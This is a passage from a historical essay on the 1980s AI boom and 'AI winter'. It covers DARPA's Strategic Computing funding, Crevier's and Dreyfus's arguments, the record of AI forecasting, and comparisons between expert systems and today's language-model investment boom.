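For the 1970s, historians have to argue about DARPA's cuts without a good set of accounts. Roland and Shiman have figures for the 1980s. By DARPA's accounts, Strategic Computing spent $1,000,417,776 between 1983 and 1993, on computers and microelectronics as well as AI. In most years it received much less than the original plan had called for:

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
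|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million, after Congress reserved $12 million for a university centre |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |
| 1990 | $150 million | Under $100 million |

The early shortfalls had causes other than disappointment with AI. The 1985 shortfall arose mainly because some microelectronics research moved to President Reagan's missile-defence programme. That December, Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which imposed automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Like the Mansfield Amendment, the act would have hurt AI research however well the programs worked. Strategic Computing's 1986 cuts fell much harder on new computer designs than on AI.

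DARPA cut its AI funding after the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in September 1987. Schwartz thought that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for particular tasks and that nobody had found general principles behind them. Existing methods did not work on larger problems, and he did not believe that more money would produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Spending on expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

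The AI winter does not show in Strategic Computing's total budget, which peaked in 1988, just as these cuts began. Schwartz moved money from AI and its applications to software and other support for parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors.

The driverless vehicle was the most visible casualty. In its demonstration of November 1987, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day a panel of officials and researchers visited the test site, and DARPA ended the vehicle's development on the panel's recommendations. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the contractor, Martin Marietta, was "shopping" for existing techniques to get through each demonstration instead of using new research. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, which one officer dismissed as huge, slow and painted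 white. DARPA cancelled what remained of the project in April 1988.

This episode comes closer to Crevier's pattern than anything DARPA did to the three favoured universities in the 1970s. The agency promised too much, and its new manager cut funding because he judged that the methods would not work on larger problems. Even so, funding fell only to about two-thirds of its earlier level, and DARPA's leadership later restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

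### How long the winter lasted, and who paid for the boom

Haigh, who denies that there was a winter in the 1970s, agrees with Crevier about this one. He calls it the real AI winter and says it followed a "government-funded AI bubble" and lasted two decades. Crevier published in 1993, when he had seen only the first few years, so he could not have known it would last so long.

Haigh's emphasis on government money needs some qualification. If companies were spending over $1 billion on AI by 1985, they had already matched what Strategic Computing spent over its whole life, only part of which went to AI. Governments helped start the boom. DARPA had supported the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon laboratories for years and had paid for the programming language John McDermott used to write XCON. Public programmes also made AI look like a matter of national survival. But companies probably used mostly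 their own money for the spending they later regretted.

The evidence for a two-decade slump varies in quality. Haigh looks at how often phrases appeared in printed books. "Expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and then both fell steeply. By 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. He also notes that no Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, was given for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

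These are measures of reputation, whereas his case against a winter in the 1970s relied mainly on a society's membership. Word counts are especially ill-suited to a period when researchers were avoiding the name "AI", as Drew McDermott had foreseen they would. Work on neural networks continued under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Haigh says that the decline in discussion probably understates how well AI held up in teaching and research. In 1991, for example, the ACM and another professional society included AI and robotics among the ten subjects that every computer science student should cover. South Korea's AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The winter was long for the expert-systems industry and the name "AI", but milder for research.

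Haigh also writes that by the end of the 1980s the apocalypse was happening "just as described" by Drew McDermott, which overstates the collapse. Most of the start-ups disappeared, but Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived by building customised systems for clients. The Fifth Generation project missed its most ambitious goals but ran until 1992. Strategic Computing faded from view without a public reckoning and paid out its last funds in 1993.

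### What survived

Some of DARPA's projects worked. A navy expert system called FRESH, which helped assign ships in the Pacific, did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff about 15 hours. Speech recognition, which DARPA had abandoned in the 1970s, met or exceeded the ambitious targets of the 1983 plan. Carnegie Mellon kept developing its own driverless vehicles, and one later reached 62 miles an hour on a highway.

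The best-known survivor is DART, a military logistics planning program that the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report only that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war to justify what Strategic Computing spent on AI. This is a smaller claim than the popular one, that DART repaid everything DARPA had ever invested in AI. They give no calculation, and it is hard to put a reliable price on faster planning in a war. DART is still good evidence that expert systems could do valuable work on a well-defined planning problem, as XCON had done at Digital.

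## What Crevier drew from the cycle, and how it has held up

Crevier's main lesson is that a program's success on a simplified problem is little evidence of how the same method will do on a real one. People who were in the laboratories at the time remembered much the same thing. Danny Hillis, in a recollection quoted by Muehlhauser, said that a few years after his first visit to MIT "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". He said researchers had invented powerful methods, but these didn't seem to work on larger problems.

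The book's other lesson is that people can learn from this sort of mistake. Crevier says that older researchers came to distrust their own schedules and cautioned younger colleagues when the money returned (p. 144), and articles from the time support him. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who was in charge of AI at MIT, told *Fortune* magazine that when funding was scarce, AI researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He worried that a new fad would end in disappointment too. His remarks, made eleven years before Crevier's book came out, also support Moravec's story of laboratories promising DARPA more and more. In 1984 Minsky and Schank argued in the same magazine that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computing had made practical.

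The warnings did little to slow the boom. Many of the people spending the money were executives and officials who had no 1960s forecasts of their own to regret. Experience didn't make every researcher cautious either. Feigenbaum, who had worked on DENDRAL in the 1960s, became one of the loudest enthusiasts of the 1980s. Crevier describes the field at the end of the 1970s as "older and wiser" (p. 196), but the description fits some of its members much better than others.

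### Dreyfus

Crevier also learned from Hubert Dreyfus, AI's least popular critic, who argued that people rely on a background of habit, bodily skill and context that they could never write out as rules. A visitor who hears that the baby is asleep lowers her voice without consulting a rule about babies and volume. A programmer who wrote such a rule would soon need exceptions, such as when the house is on fire, and then exceptions to those. Dreyfus later described this as the difference between "knowing-how" and "knowing-that". The programs of the 1960s had only knowing-that, and he thought more rules would not supply knowing-how, because rules make sense only to somebody who already has the background.

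AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism badly. Simon called the 1965 report "garbage". Papert arranged a chess match between Dreyfus and an MIT program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. He complained in print that he had never said a computer would never play chess. Crevier concluded that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments" (p. 125). But he also pointed out that by the early 1970s few people still believed one of the ideas Dreyfus attacked, that the brain works like a set of on-off switches (p. 126).

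Muehlhauser, who largely agrees with Crevier about Dreyfus, noticed that in the 1965 report Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the explicit symbols and rules of his day. The distinction matters more now than it did in 1993. The narrower claim has held up well, since nobody has produced general intelligence by writing down rules. The broader claim has not, because large language models run on digital computers and learn a good deal of the unstated background from enormous quantities of text. In 2007 Dreyfus said, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He had won the argument about rules, but other researchers were still working on machines that learn.

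### Common sense by 2020

Despite this history, Crevier did not expect AI to keep disappointing people forever. He predicted that computers would be able to reason at a common-sense level "by 2020 or so", according to the Publishers Weekly review. According to Burton's review on Fishpond, Crevier ended the book by asking whether people were creating the next intelligent species on Earth, and he thought the answer would be a major concern of the 21st century.

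Neither reviewer gives Crevier's reason for choosing 2020. The publisher's description of his book mentions researchers who hoped to teach computers common sense "early in the next century", and lists Cyc among the projects he covered. Cyc tried to write down everyday knowledge in a formal notation that many different programs could use. If Crevier based his choice on those researchers' hopes, he was relying on the kind of optimism that his book gives plenty of reasons to distrust.

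The other likely basis is the growth of computing power. Muehlhauser cites a collection of forecasts that includes only three of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the brain. Moravec (1998) makes such an estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* A computer needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do the job of the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, managed the equivalent of 3 million MIPS.

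Moravec expected cheap computers to reach the full figure in the 2020s, close to Crevier's date, but this doesn't show that Crevier reasoned the same way. A hardware projection also estimates only when computers will be fast enough, not when somebody will know how to program them.

Taken strictly, the forecast was too early. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) still listed humanlike common sense among AI's open challenges, and conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than expected. By late 2026, talking to a machine is ordinary. Language models answer questions about everyday situations that no programmer wrote rules for, and it is hard to see how they could do that without a working grasp of what people know and want.

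If the standard is reasoning about everyday situations roughly as well as an ordinary person, at least in words, machines probably met it between Mitchell's paper and the end of 2026. Crevier's 27-year forecast was off by about six years at most, whereas Simon's ten-year forecast for chess was off by thirty.

Crevier may still have been right about the date, but for the wrong reason. If he was counting on projects like Cyc, he expected people to write the knowledge down, which had been slow work even for MYCIN's narrow subject. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, describes language models as another way of capturing knowledge, from text on the internet. This knowledge is uncurated and sometimes wrong, but there is a great deal of it, and nobody has to interview a specialist to get it.

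### Are AI forecasts always too optimistic?

Readers of histories like Crevier's often conclude that they can discount any forecast about AI. In a typical example, American Heritage (2001) said that thinking computers "were once right around the corner" and were now "far off", citing the failed forecasts of Minsky and Simon among its evidence.

Muehlhauser thinks this miscounts the failures. In his view, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and the boom of the early 1980s was about narrow programs that companies could sell. Crevier's own recollection is consistent with this. He wrote that when he first read about expert systems, broad AI seemed as if it "might still be many years away", but programs that captured an expert's decisions on one narrow task suddenly looked close. The three forecasts by Moravec and Waltz also had little to do with expert systems. The record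 therefore includes only one clear failure of forecasts about human-level AI, since the other failure was commercial.

Muehlhauser admits that the evidence is mixed. The 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, which he dismisses as a hook because the rest of the piece is about how hard even simple programs were to build. Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to dismiss, since its goals went well beyond narrow commercial programs. The count of three is also a minimum, because about 70% of the 65 forecasts in the collection come from three groups, and Muehlhauser found several others that the compilers had missed. Still, a widespread belief in the early 1980s that human-level machines were near should have left more evidence than this.

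A defender of Crevier can accept all of that and still argue that the two booms rested on the same bad inference. The *Fortune* article called it the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating a simple program that works as the beginning of a practical, intelligent machine. People generalized from a table of blocks to the world in the 1960s, and from XCON, which had one unusually suitable customer, to business in general in the 1980s. Senator adds that people can make a version of this mistake even when the program works. A program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors' productivity, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

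This reply seems right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people usually draw. After two booms, it is reasonable to ask how a demonstration was chosen and what it leaves out. But the booms can't be used to estimate when a better method will arrive, and someone who had learned only to discount every forecast would have had no way to notice one.

Later forecasts don't show a simple pattern of optimism. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection Muehlhauser used, has six predictions from before 1980, and these probably put human-level AI systematically sooner than later ones did. Forecasts from before and after 2000 place it about the same number of years ahead. This is a little suspicious, because if people in 1995 and 2010 both say "thirty years", the predicted date has moved from 2025 to 2040. But the median forecast in the collection falls in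 the 2030s, so at least half of the forecasts cannot have failed yet.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, reports that the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence moved by only about a year between surveys in 2016 and 2022. In the next survey, their forecasts of human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, and they had generally underestimated how fast AI would progress during 2023. The earlier dates may be an overreaction to an exciting year. The underestimate for 2023 is firmer evidence because it compares a forecast with what happened. Shannon had warned about this kind of error in 1963, in the same article where he called machines that outsmart people a distant prospect. He wrote that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so prophecies are often "far too conservative".

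### Comparisons with the present boom

Senator makes the most detailed comparison between expert systems and language models, in a paper for the AI association that held the 1984 panel. Eight papers at the association's first conference, in 1980, had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. Language models appeared in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference is now much larger, so the raw counts make the difference look bigger than it is, but growth in attendance alone does not explain a rise from two to 264 in two years.

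The money has grown even more. Companies spent about $1 billion on AI in 1985, or roughly $3 billion in 2024 prices, and corporate investment in AI in 2024 exceeded $252 billion. The two figures probably don't count quite the same things, but different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of more than eighty times. Specialised hardware is back as well. Small companies made Lisp machines for a small market, whereas some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips, so cheaper general-purpose computers are less likely to displace them.

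Senator sees three ways for a boom to end. It can end in disillusionment, as the expert systems boom did. It can deflate slowly as people work out what the technology is good for, which is the outcome Senator hopes for. Or the technology can meet its expectations and transform the world, as the internet did. Senator advises researchers to be careful about their claims and to expect any new technique to become one component of larger systems. This happened to expert systems when rule processing became a feature of ordinary databases.

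The comparison is weakest on what the technology can do. Senator deliberately leaves aside whether language models can reason and looks at how earlier techniques fared once people understood their limits. But what the technology could do decided how the earlier booms ended. Expert systems could not learn, had no common sense and needed people to write every rule. Those faults explain much of the collapse of the 1980s. Language models have different faults, and a history of that collapse can't show that these will have the same result. Senator also cites an estimate that 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing. If that is accurate, it shows how hard it is to fit a new tool into a business, which was also a problem with expert systems, but it doesn't measure what the tool can do.

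Haigh, who doubts that the 1970s had an AI winter at all, is harsher about the present. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), he wrote that few if any companies had shown major savings from generative AI, and that investors were acting on faith that bigger language models would lead to general intelligence. He thought the models had so far proved useful mainly to programmers, by predicting the next piece of code. That description was soon out of date, because by the end of 2026 AI agents were often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

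Haigh expects investors to lose out even if AI lives up to the hype, because investors in the hottest areas always do. Railroads transformed the United States in the late 1800s, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. In March 2000 Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company. When Haigh wrote, it was no longer in the top fifty, although its sales and profits had grown. "Always" is too strong, but the examples show that people can be right about a technology and still pay far too much for a share of it.

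Moravec had taken a similar view of the 1980s. In a review of Harvey Newquist's history of the AI business, *The Brain Makers* (1994), he called the boom one of the decade's "smaller speculative bubbles" and wrote that machine intelligence was producing results in companies in the 1990s.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

In Crevier's cycle, investment follows the technology's performance. But in the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell sharply while the technology kept improving rapidly.

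That is possible because a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and a company can build working models without earning back what they cost. Investors in Lisp machines lost their money in much the same way, although the machines' buyers could keep their programs.

A fall in share prices could contribute to an AI winter, though it would not amount to one by itself. Much of today's research depends on companies that need to raise very large sums for computers, and if investors refuse, laboratories could lose funding while their methods are still improving.
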